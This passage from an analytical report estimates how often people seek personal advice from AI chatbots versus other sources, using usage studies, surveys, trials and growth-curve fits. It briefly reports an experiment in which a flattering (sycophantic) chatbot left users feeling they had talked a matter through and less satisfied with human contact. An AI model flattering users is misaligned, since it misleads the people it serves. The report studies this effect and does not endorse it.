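|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 28.3% | 5.1 billion | 7.3 |
| Practical Guidance without tutoring | 18.1% | 3.3 billion | 4.7 |
| Relationships and Personal Reflection | 1.9% | 340 million | 0.5 |

The average user asks for guidance about once a day under the broad definition, but sends only one such message a fortnight under the narrow one. This 15-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of category, because the users and messages are the same. Even the narrow count comes to 49 million messages a day, so people can truthfully call this kind of use rare for each user or enormous in total.

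The calculation applies shares from a sample covering more than a year to a single month's volume, although the shares were changing. Writing, for instance, fell from 34% of messages to 24% in a year. Individual use also varies widely around the average. Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. If, for illustration, they made up 30% of users, they would have sent about 39 messages a week each, against 20 for everyone else. A forecast for a whole population therefore shouldn't assume that older people use chatbots as much as young adults do.

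### Personal guidance and emotional conversations on Claude

Anthropic came closer to measuring advice directly. In March and April 2026, its researchers sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these (5.9%) as conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?"

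The researchers gave each one a single area of life, according to its most prominent topic:

| Area of life | Share of guidance conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Career | 26% | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 24% | 1.4% |

"Everything else" includes personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. Relationships are a distant third, which fits their low share in the ChatGPT study. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's users don't represent the public, and most use it mainly for work, so the large share for careers may not hold for other chatbots.

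Filtering for unique users keeps heavy users from dominating the 6% figure, but it also means the figure isn't a share of all Claude conversations. If users asked for guidance in none of the 361,000 discarded conversations, the share of the original million would be 3.8%. The share could also be above 6% if people with many conversations ask for guidance more often than others.

The 6% figure is a share of conversations, so the share of users who ask Claude for guidance could be different. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a month. If each conversation has a 6% chance of being a request for guidance, 71% of users will ask for guidance at least once that month. If instead a small group uses Claude only for guidance and the others never ask for it, the same 6% of conversations will come from only 6% of users.

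The study excluded questions that sought facts or opinions in general terms, which probably removed some questions people asked to help them make a decision. It can also miss people seeking emotional support, because someone who wants comfort after a funeral may never ask what to do. The 6% is therefore probably too low if advice includes both.

A year earlier, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning that people talked to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need. The sample was about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025. The six qualifying types were interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic role-play and sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, so most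 of the 2.9% was advice or support.

The figures of 2.9% for 2025 and 6% for 2026 are not evidence of growth, because the two studies counted different things. The 2025 definition excluded most questions about health or money. Without those two areas, the 2026 figure is about 3.7%, which still includes legal and parenting questions. The remaining gap is small enough that the change of classifier or the filter for unique users could explain it.

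The 2025 study also shows how hard it is to enforce a definition. Anthropic instructed the classifier to exclude work by professionals, such as writing up a counselling case, but still found people drafting clinical documents and assessment materials in conversations the classifier had labelled as counselling. The study left out some genuine cases too. In a separate check on 116,015 conversations, 86% of those that Claude judged emotionally significant fell into at least one of the six types. The other 14% often involved medical information, the meaning of dreams or the analysis of poems, which the researchers had deliberately excluded. Someone asking about a frightening diagnosis could easily be in that 14%.

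### What Microsoft's Copilot data add

The topics people raise with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, differ greatly between phones and desktop computers. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour of the day and in every month, and people wanted advice as well as information. On desktop computers, work and technical questions dominated during business hours (GeekWire, 2025), even though the sample left out enterprise and school accounts.

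A chatbot that people use mostly at a desk will therefore seem to attract less advice-seeking than one they carry around, which may be one reason to treat Claude's 6% as low for chatbots in general. Voice use may be another. OpenAI has found, as Anthropic notes, that emotional topics come up more often in spoken conversations, and ChatGPT's voice feature had reached 250 million weekly users by November 2026.

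Copilot's classifier also labels topic and intent separately, which makes it better suited to measuring advice than OpenAI's list of topics. It can distinguish someone looking up a drug from someone wondering whether to stop taking it. But it works from a summary of each conversation, which can easily omit the sentence that made a factual question personal.

*It's About Time*, Microsoft's own digest of the study, describes advice as "on the rise", with more users asking about relationships, decisions and life planning. This supports the ChatGPT finding that personal use grows as a product matures. The Copilot data give a ranking of topics and a direction of change but no number of episodes, so they can inform a growth assumption but can't supply a starting value.

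### From messages to episodes

OpenAI reports shares of messages, while Anthropic reports shares of conversations. Long conversations count for more when messages are the unit, so the two companies' figures can differ widely even when people use their chatbots in the same way. The formula for episode share uses a third unit, the episode.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 1.9% could differ partly because of conversation length, as well as because the companies use different definitions. Suppose people seek guidance in six of every 100 conversations. If those six have 10 messages each and the other 94 have 4 each, guidance accounts for 14% of messages. If the six have 3 messages each and the others average 8, it accounts for 2%.

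If an episode takes five messages, the average ChatGPT user has 0.4 episodes a month counting only the narrow category, and 4 counting all Practical Guidance except tutoring. If an episode can take two to ten messages, the range is 0.2 to 10 a month.

Anthropic's 6% can help narrow this down roughly. If users had sought personal guidance in 6% of their ChatGPT messages in July 2025, the average user would have sent 1.5 such messages a week, or had about 1.3 episodes a month, assuming five messages per episode. This estimate applies a share of conversations on one product to messages on another. It is still a more sensible starting point than either of OpenAI's categories, because Anthropic was at least trying to measure personal guidance.

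These averages cover every weekly ChatGPT user, including those who never ask for advice, so they already combine reach and intensity among users. A forecaster should therefore multiply them by the number of weekly users. Multiplying by the smaller number who use ChatGPT for advice would count reach twice.

The same logic helps to reconcile usage data with surveys. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 20% of American chatbot users had used one for emotional support or advice, while only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. If a fifth of ChatGPT's users sent all of those messages, they would average 2.4 a week each, or about two episodes a month, which is plausible. The match is loose, because Pew asked Americans about any past use and the ChatGPT figures cover one week worldwide.

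### ChatGPT in late 2026 and the comparison with Google

ChatGPT has grown a great deal since the study. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. On 31 July, later than it had hoped, OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users. That figure covered all of the company's products, including its programming tool, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November ChatGPT itself had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months and 71% more than in July 2025.

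At the 2025 averages, those 1.2 billion people would send about 31 billion messages a week, including 8.7 billion in the broad category and 590 million in the narrow one. Those averages are probably out of date, because individual people's use of ChatGPT was already growing and becoming more personal.

The November user count came with a claim by Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer products at OpenAI, that ChatGPT's search-type queries now equal about a fifth of Google's. Fry made the claim in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz of the technology newsletter Big Technology. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes his counting rule: "Every time you ask a question and go search the web, that's a search." Fry gave questions about finance and health as examples, because their answers need to be current and factual.

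The rule leaves out everything that ChatGPT answers without looking at the web. Definitions and simple instructions don't count, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI заявила про стрімке зростання пошуку через ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Verge. It adds that OpenAI didn't disclose the source of its figure for Google, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company hasn't explained how it made the comparison.

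Google reported more than 5 trillion searches a year in January 2025, or about 13.7 billion a day. A fifth of that is roughly 2.7 billion a day, or 19 billion a week, which comes to about 16 for each weekly ChatGPT user. In July 2025, people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages of every kind in a week. If OpenAI's figure is right, weekly queries that trigger a web search now outnumber all weekly messages 16 months earlier.

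Counting only searches, ChatGPT's volume has risen almost fivefold relative to Google's, from an estimated 4% in 2025 to about a fifth. The 2025 estimate relies on a figure cited by Ahrefs, that 24% of ChatGPT prompts were pure search. Gizmodo's 2025 figure of about a sixth of Google's volume isn't comparable, because it counted all 2.5 billion daily prompts, including requests to write poems and fix code. Some of the rise may be due to OpenAI, which decides when ChatGPT consults the web. If ChatGPT now does so more readily, the count would go up even if people asked nothing new.

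For advice, the one-fifth figure is too high in some respects and too low in others. Many searches on either service have nothing to do with a person's own life. But ChatGPT has little reason to search the web when someone asks how to apologise to a brother, so the count would miss much of the advice about relationships and feelings. The ratio is good evidence that people now ask ChatGPT a large volume of questions they could have typed into Google. It doesn't measure AI's share of advice, partly because most people never relied mainly on Google for help with personal problems.

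### What the logs leave out

Each company has data only on its own product. If someone asks ChatGPT about a pension, Gemini about a rash and a companion app about loneliness, no single firm's data would show all three, and adding up the firms' user counts would count that person three times. Products without published data may also differ from those with it. Anthropic warns that services built for role-play, therapy or medical advice could have very different patterns. It also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, so a low figure for such use on Claude partly reflects that training.

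Usage data leave out people who don't use chatbots, who were about half of US adults in Pew's survey. Their questions to friends, doctors and search engines all belong in the denominator of episode share. That denominator is the main thing usage data lack. OpenAI can count every message about relationships sent to ChatGPT in a week, but it can't count the conversations about relationships that people had in person.

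Companies also define the categories, run the classifiers, and decide what to publish and when. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. OpenAI presents the growth of "Asking" as a sign that people value ChatGPT as an adviser, an interpretation that helps it sell the product. This is no reason to doubt the counts themselves, but a company can easily make a trend appear or vanish by changing its categories. A regular series with fixed definitions would therefore be more valuable than another one-off study.

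The record also stops when the person closes the chat, so it doesn't show whether a user who asked whether to see a doctor ever went. Transcripts don't reliably show who else the person consulted, either. In the 2026 Claude study, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, but the others may have had one without mentioning it. Anthropic proposes having Claude interview users afterward. This could show what people did with the guidance, but it would reach only people who had already chosen to ask an AI.

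## How much advice people seek, and whether AI replaces other sources

To convert a count of AI advice episodes into a share, a forecaster needs the total number of advice episodes from all sources, which nobody measures directly. Reasonable estimates range from about 7 to about 42 episodes per adult per month, mostly because they use different cutoffs for how trivial a request for advice can be and still count.

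### A low and a high estimate

Medical visits are the easiest part to estimate. The family-doctor survey's average of 0.71 consultations in four weeks comes to 0.77 in a calendar month. Some people go only for an injection or a repeat prescription, not for advice, so the low estimate counts half of the consultations and the high estimate counts all of them.

The amount of advice people seek from friends and family is much harder to estimate. Surveys of social networks usually ask how many people someone can confide in, not how often they do. The low estimate assumes one request a week, roughly the number of problems a person might remember raising. The high estimate assumes one a day, which would include asking a partner whether a rash looks worse or whether a text message sounds rude.

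Usage data suggest that the average weekly ChatGPT user seeks personal guidance from it about 1.3 times a month, or about 4 times if we count everything in OpenAI's broad "practical guidance" category except tutoring. About a third of US adults use chatbots at least several times a week, so the averages across all US adults are about 0.43 and 1.33 times a month.

| Source | Low assumption | Low | High assumption | High |
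|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, family, colleagues | One request a week | 4.3 | One a day | 30.4 |
| Search engines, websites, books | One a fortnight | 2.2 | Two a week | 8.7 |
| Doctors and other health staff | Half of consultations | 0.4 | All consultations | 0.8 |
| Therapists and counsellors | 2% of adults, monthly | 0.02 | 10% of adults, fortnightly | 0.2 |
| Lawyers, clergy, financial and other advisers | One a year | 0.1 | One a month | 1.0 |
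| AI chatbots | Personal guidance only | 0.43 | All practical guidance except tutoring | 1.33 |
| Total per adult per month | | 7.5 | | 42.4 |

Only the rows for doctors and AI are based on data. The others are assumptions, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the total. The row for friends and family affects the estimate most, because it makes up 58% of the low total and 72% of the high one. Professionals of all kinds make up only 5% to 7%, so better counts of medical visits would hardly improve the estimate.

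The two totals differ by a factor of almost six, but AI's share differs much less, at about 6% in the low column and 3% in the high one. This is because a lower threshold for what counts as advice includes more small questions, both to chatbots and to friends. Forecasters need to apply the same threshold to the AI count and the total, because mixing the columns produces much larger errors. Dividing the broad AI count by a total based on the low assumptions for everyone else gives 16%, and dividing the narrow AI count by the high total gives 1%.

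Health offers a check on these totals. In YouGov's survey, healthcare professionals accounted for a third of first choices among the four main sources (the others were search engines, friends or family, and AI). If people consult these sources in the same proportions overall, the 0.4 to 0.8 medical consultations a month imply 1.2 to 2.3 health episodes a month across all four. Health would then be about a sixth of the low total or a twentieth of the high one. A sixth seems plausible and a twentieth seems too little, which is some reason to think that one request a day to friends and family is too high. The check is rough because YouGov's figures count only people's first choices.

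A sensible central estimate is 18 episodes of advice-seeking a month, or about four a week, with 17 of the 18 going to sources other than AI. This estimate is about 2.4 times the low total, and the high total is about 2.4 times the estimate. Researchers could improve on it cheaply by messaging a random sample of adults a few times a day to ask whether they had sought advice since the last message, and from whom. Psychologists already count social contacts this way, and adding one question to their surveys would measure how often people seek advice overall, which is the missing denominator for AI's share.

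### Replacing a source, adding to it, or answering an unasked question

A man who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology instead of ringing his brother has replaced one source with another. A patient who uses it to read up on a diagnosis before an appointment, or to check afterwards what the doctor meant, has added AI to a source she would have consulted anyway. People also ask AI questions they would otherwise have asked nobody, because the questions are embarrassing or come up at three in the morning.

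Cost can also keep people from asking. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The high-stakes questions in the study included medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Anthropic didn't publish how many users gave this reason, so the finding shows that AI meets some otherwise unmet need, but not how much.

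The apology is a case of displacement, while the patient's extra reading and the questions at three in the morning are induced demand (unless the patient would otherwise have used a search engine, in which case AI has displaced the search). Induced episodes add to the total. If *H* is the number of episodes that would go to all other sources in a world without AI, *A* is the number that go to AI, and *d* is the displacement rate, meaning the number of other episodes lost for each AI episode, then:

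total = H + (1 − d) × A

Suppose that *H* is 17 a month, as in the central estimate, and that people one day take 10 episodes a month to AI, many times more than now:

| Displacement rate | Other sources | AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every AI episode replaces another) | 7 | 10 | 17 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| 0 (no AI episode replaces another) | 17 | 10 | 27 | 37% |
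| −0.1 (one in ten leads to an extra human episode) | 18 | 10 | 28 | 36% |

In the third row, AI handles more than a third of all advice-seeking, while people consult friends, doctors and websites as often as before. In the last row, people consult these other sources more, because chatbots often tell them to see a doctor or talk to a partner, and some who would otherwise have done nothing follow that suggestion. A forecast that AI will handle 37% of advice episodes therefore doesn't imply that people will talk to each other less.

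The displacement rate also affects how hard it is for AI to reach a large share. To handle half of all episodes, AI would need 8.5 a month per adult if each one replaced an episode from another source. If none did, it would need 17, and people would have to seek advice twice as often as they would without AI. This is possible, because asking a chatbot is quick and doesn't require a favour, but it is a much stronger assumption than that people switch sources.

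The rate counts episodes that AI takes from every other source, including search engines. If AI displaces five episodes a month and three would have been web searches, human advisers lose only two. Measuring the effect on human contact therefore requires a separate rate for human advisers.

### Survey evidence on replacement

The most directly relevant survey, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, covered 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* (Wong, 2026) reports that 34.1% of respondents had ever used AI chatbots for mental health. Recent users talked more with friends and family than other respondents did, but they did not seek more professional help.

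The result fits better with AI adding to human support than replacing it. If young people were mainly replacing friends with chatbots, we might expect users to talk less with friends. The result also fits the possibility that people having a bad time talk more to everyone, including chatbots.

A survey of younger people also found AI use alongside other help. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), the later of the two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21, those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice. For example, if 17% of the others used a chatbot this way, 28% of those who had spoken to a physician would have. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). It differs from the *JAMA Network Open* result on professional help, but the two surveys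 also covered different ages and asked different questions.

Anthropic's logs also suggest this, since 22% of people mentioned another source of support, so at least that share used AI alongside other sources. But Anthropic says it can't measure whom people would have asked without AI, which is needed to calculate a displacement rate.

Some pollsters have simply asked people whether they have replaced someone with AI. Ingham (2026), in *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend*, reports a survey for thortful, an online greeting card company:

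| Ever chose AI instead of | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| A friend | 16.8% |
| A parent | 8.2% |
| A partner | 7.2% |
| A boss | 7.2% |
| A doctor | 5.8% |
| A lawyer | 4.0% |

In the same survey, 68.3% said they had never chosen AI over a person for advice or support. The company published neither the sample size nor the dates, and it sells cards for friends to send each other, so it benefits from a story about neglected friendships. Still, the answers are direct evidence that AI sometimes replaces a person.

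The list can't show which advisers lose the largest share of requests. Friends top it partly because people ask them for advice so often, which creates more chances to skip them. If someone who consults friends 50 times a year and a doctor eight times skipped one conversation with a friend and one visit to the doctor, friends would lose 2% of that person's requests and the doctor more than 12%.

### Why correlations can't settle it

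People's circumstances, most clearly distress, affect both their use of chatbots and their contact with others. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with mental health, compared with almost half of users in severe distress.

A made-up example shows how misleading the resulting comparison can be. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people are having a hard month. Without AI, each of those 300 would talk to friends about their problems ten times, and each of the other 700 would do so four times. Half of the 300 and a fifth of the 700 use a chatbot, which replaces exactly one conversation with a friend for each user.

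The 290 chatbot users then average 6.1 conversations with friends, and the 710 non-users average 5.3. A survey would show that users talk *more* with friends, even though AI has reduced how often each of them does so. The *JAMA Network Open* result could have arisen this way. Statistically adjusting for distress would help, but surveys measure distress crudely and usually miss the specific quarrel or diagnosis that led someone to seek advice.

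The bias can also run the other way. People with few friends may turn to chatbots because they have nobody to ask, which would make it look as if AI use had left them with fewer friends. This is the main difficulty in interpreting *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, though the associations were fairly weak (standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17).

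Zhang and colleagues followed people for a year but measured time with others only at the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. Almost two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, and Character.AI users are an unusual group. The results are equally compatible with companion chatbots displacing time with others and with lonely people using chatbots more.

### What happened when researchers assigned or removed AI

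Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses AI. Most report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.2 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and asked a random half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

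Two weeks without AI increased in-person interaction by 0.18 SD and reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD, relative to the one-day group. Daily questionnaires also showed 0.15 SD more social interactions. The paper's abstract also reports more time spent socialising, but that difference was not statistically significant on average (p = 0.08). It grew over the two weeks. Time spent working didn't change detectably.

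Participants' answers suggest that some of the extra contact came from asking people for help. In open-ended responses at the end, 7.7% of those who had given up AI mentioned turning to people for assistance or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The researchers asked how participants' social interactions had changed but did not ask where they had taken each question, so the 7.7% isn't a displacement rate.

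The trial is good evidence that AI displaces some human contact, but weaker evidence that it displaces human advice. Participants lost access to AI for every purpose, and 84% had used it most often for productivity. Brainstorming with a colleague counts as extra contact in the trial but not as an advice episode. Some participants may also have saved personal questions until they could use ChatGPT again, which would make the trial understate displacement.

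Selection and dropout may also have affected the results. To qualify, people had to accept $40 a week for giving up AI, which excluded those who valued it most. By the final survey, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, so the people remaining in each group may have differed. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and got similar results.

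The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but was unrelated to how many minutes a day they used it. Perhaps people gradually stop asking others once they are used to asking AI. Displacement would then grow with time, which matters for forecasts a decade ahead. But the researchers couldn't assign account age at random, so the pattern could also arise because early adopters differ from later ones.

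Trials that give people a chatbot have found less. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Chatting had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more, over twice the size of the effect on in-person contact when people gave up AI. The null result therefore doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues. New users who are paid to chat may also behave differently from people who have chosen to rely on a chatbot.

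Other experiments compare one style of chatbot with another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally ask. Those who used the flattering one felt 0.26 SD more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. That feeling could plausibly keep people who have asked an AI from also asking a person.

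In a longer, three-week study of 1,364 people, the same researchers found no such change in behaviour. Users of the flattering chatbot spent about as much time with others as users of the neutral one (a difference of −0.03 SD), though they were less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups used AI, so the comparison would not show any displacement that both chatbots caused.

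In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and measured how comfortable they felt asking other people for advice. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, another had access to earlier sessions, and the third had a questionnaire the user had filled in beforehand. Users of the first two versions became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts, while users of the questionnaire version stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Every participant used AI, so the fall might have happened anyway after five days of thinking about difficult relationships. People who feel less comfortable asking a friend may also still ask.

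### A trial that could measure displacement

A better trial would block only personal advice and record where else people sought it. Researchers could recruit a random sample of adults who use chatbots. For a random half, the chatbot would decline questions about their own lives for three months but still help with everything else, including work and homework. All participants would use their phones to report, several times a week, whether they had sought advice, from whom and about what.

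Suppose the blocked group took 3 fewer episodes a month to AI than the other group, and 1.2 more to other sources. The displacement rate would be 1.2 / 3, or 0.4. The other 1.8 episodes would be induced demand, meaning questions people don't ask when they can't ask AI. The records would also show whether the 1.2 extra episodes went to friends, doctors or search engines.

The trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a difference of 1.2 in the monthly number of other episodes, if that number varies between people with a standard deviation of 10. Participants would also need a way to bypass the block in an emergency, since some people ask chatbots about suicide or chest pain. Another version would leave everyone's access alone and encourage a random half to bring more of their personal questions to AI. It would need many more participants, because encouragement changes behaviour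 less than a block does.

Trials can also miss changes in advice-seeking because of the outcomes they measure. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another randomised trial, measured loneliness separately from how much people socialised, because someone can feel isolated while seeing others often. Neither measure counts requests for advice. After adopting AI, a person might see friends just as often but stop asking them about money.

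Even this design would show only what happens when one person loses AI while their friends keep it. By 2036, people may be less used to giving advice, or may answer with "have you asked ChatGPT?", and a trial that assigns individuals can't reproduce that change. Assigning whole colleges or workplaces would come closer.

Until someone runs such a trial, the displacement rate is a matter of judgement. It is probably above zero, because some people told researchers that they had asked friends and relatives once AI was gone. It is probably also below one, because some users had no affordable professional to ask and others consult both AI and people about the same problem. A range of 0.2 to 0.8, with a central estimate of 0.5, seems reasonable, but the experiments don't determine any of those numbers.

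Whether AI replaces other sources or adds to them currently barely affects the total. Even if every AI episode had replaced another, other sources would have lost only 3% to 6% of their episodes on the estimates above. A loss that small would be very hard to find in national surveys of friendship or counts of medical visits, so a flat trend in either is no evidence against displacement. Once people take ten episodes a month to AI, its share will differ by more than ten percentage points depending on whether those episodes replace others or add to them.

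### Whether people act on the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a large study of whether people follow AI's advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 participants were chosen to represent the UK population. Most talked with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular AI models, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

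Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. The researchers' software rated advice as high-stakes if it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. More than 60% of people given such advice reported following it, which wasn't reliably different from the rate for low-stakes advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. People don't seem to become much more cautious about AI when the stakes are higher.

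In the control group, which chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Most of the 75.6% may therefore reflect suggestions that are easy to follow, or participants' wish to give the answer they think researchers want. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what was specific to personal advice, though it still depends on self-report, since nobody checked whether participants had really spoken to a manager or started going to bed earlier.

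Some people may also have followed advice to do something they already intended to do. However, participants were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which suggests that the chatbot gave at least some of them a new idea. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was.

The study found no lasting benefit specific to following advice about personal problems. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the groups no longer differed by the follow-up. Participants who followed advice reported better wellbeing than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. If people judge advice by how their lives turn out, results like these might limit how often they come back, although a single conversation in 2025 is weak evidence about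 the effects of regular use.

None of this shows that AI has more influence than a friend would, because no participant received advice from a human. The charity-donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* did compare AI advice with human advice. Participants rated the AI adviser 0.92 SD more trustworthy than the human one. Yet the differences in average donations weren't statistically significant. Participants gave £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

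One reason may be that the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amounts, £36.70 and £35.90 on average when they named a figure. An AI whose advice differed from a friend's might affect people's choices more. The decision was also small and unfamiliar, unlike whether to leave a job, so the experiment can't rule out greater influence on other decisions.

The two studies measured different things, and they don't establish how much AI advice influences decisions. People report following AI advice at high rates, so it is unreasonable to treat AI episodes as idle chat, but there is no good evidence for giving them more weight than conversations with people. For now, a forecaster should count an AI episode and a human one equally.

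## Fitting growth curves to early adoption data

Forecasters usually project ten years ahead from a few early surveys by fitting an S-curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. The method works badly when the data cover only the start of the curve. Curves with ceilings of 30% and 100% fit the best repeated survey of AI advice equally well, so forecasters have to estimate the ceiling some other way.

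### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is the share of people who have adopted by time t, and L is the ceiling. The midpoint, t₀, is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The growth rate, k, sets how steep the curve is. A logistic curve takes about 4.4/k years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, or about nine years if k is 0.5.

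In the logistic model, adoption grows at a rate of k × y × (1 − y/L) a year. The formula includes y because existing users bring in new ones, and the bracketed term shrinks towards zero as fewer people remain to adopt. With no users, growth is zero, so the model doesn't cover how a product gets its first users.

Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products spread fills that gap by adding influence from outside. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give it as:

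dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which the rest adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps because of an advertisement or a news story. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as more people adopt. A third parameter, m, is the ceiling, so the share of the population that has adopted is m × F. Counting t from the launch, the solution is:

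F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Across past products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. At those values, 3% of the eventual adopters join in the first year or so without prompting from others. Once half have joined, the rest adopt at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. New adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is a little over six here. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with a growth rate of q.

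### One fit, worked through

McBain and colleagues' two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21 are the closest we have to a repeated measurement of AI advice-seeking. The share who had ever asked AI for mental health advice was 13.1% in early 2025 and 19.2% in November 2025, about 0.7 years later. The question wording and age mix changed between the surveys, but we will assume for now that both figures are exact.

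A logistic has three unknowns and there are only two readings, so one unknown has to be assumed. The natural choice is the ceiling. Rearranging the formula then gives a straight line with slope k:

ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

With a ceiling of 50%, the left-hand side is ln(13.1/36.9) = −1.036 at the first survey and ln(19.2/30.8) = −0.473 at the second. It rose by 0.563 in 0.7 years, so k is 0.804 a year. After five more years at that rate, it reaches −0.473 + 5 × 0.804 = 3.55, which converts back to 50 / (1 + e^(−3.55)), or 49% in November 2030.

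The same steps with other ceilings give:

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate k | Midpoint | Nov 2026 | Nov 2027 | Nov 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.19 | mid-2025 | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.80 | mid-2026 | 29% | 38% | 49% |
| 100% | 0.65 | early 2028 | 31% | 47% | 86% |

All three curves pass exactly through both readings, so goodness of fit can't distinguish between them. The growth rate estimated from the readings also depends on the chosen ceiling. Using the rounded figures that Powell reported, one in eight and one in five a year apart, changes the 2030 results only slightly, to 30%, 48% and 80%.

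A third survey in November 2026 would do little to show whether the ceiling is 50% or 100%, because the two curves are only two points apart then and a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. By late 2027 the gap is nine points, which a survey of that size could probably detect if the question stayed the same.

Sampling error makes the forecast even more uncertain. The two surveys are compatible with a true rise of between about 3 and 9 points. If we hold the first reading at 13.1% and assume a ceiling of 100%, that range alone puts the 2030 figure between 52% and 96%. With a ceiling of 50%, the forecast narrows to between 40% and 50%, because the assumed ceiling largely determines the result.

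The Bass model can use one more fact, the launch date. If adoption was zero when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then each assumed ceiling gives one value of p and one of q:

| Assumed ceiling | p | q | Nov 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08 | 1.04 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.59 | 48% |
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 74% |

Every row again fits perfectly. The last row's values of p and q are close to the historical averages, but I wouldn't treat this as strong evidence for a high ceiling. Those averages come mostly from durable goods that people had to buy, and a free chatbot could easily spread faster.

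### How badly early data estimate a ceiling

With more than two data points, a computer can estimate a growth curve's ceiling along with its other parameters. The estimate will look precise, but researchers have repeatedly found that such estimates are usually too low.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why early data reveal so little about the ceiling. While adoption y is small, the term (1 − y/L) is close to 1 whatever the ceiling L is. If a product grows from 1% to 1.5% of people in a year, the growth rate k is 0.42 with a ceiling of 30% and 0.41 with a ceiling of 100%. The youth readings are high enough for the assumed ceiling to change k considerably, but still too early to show which ceiling is right.

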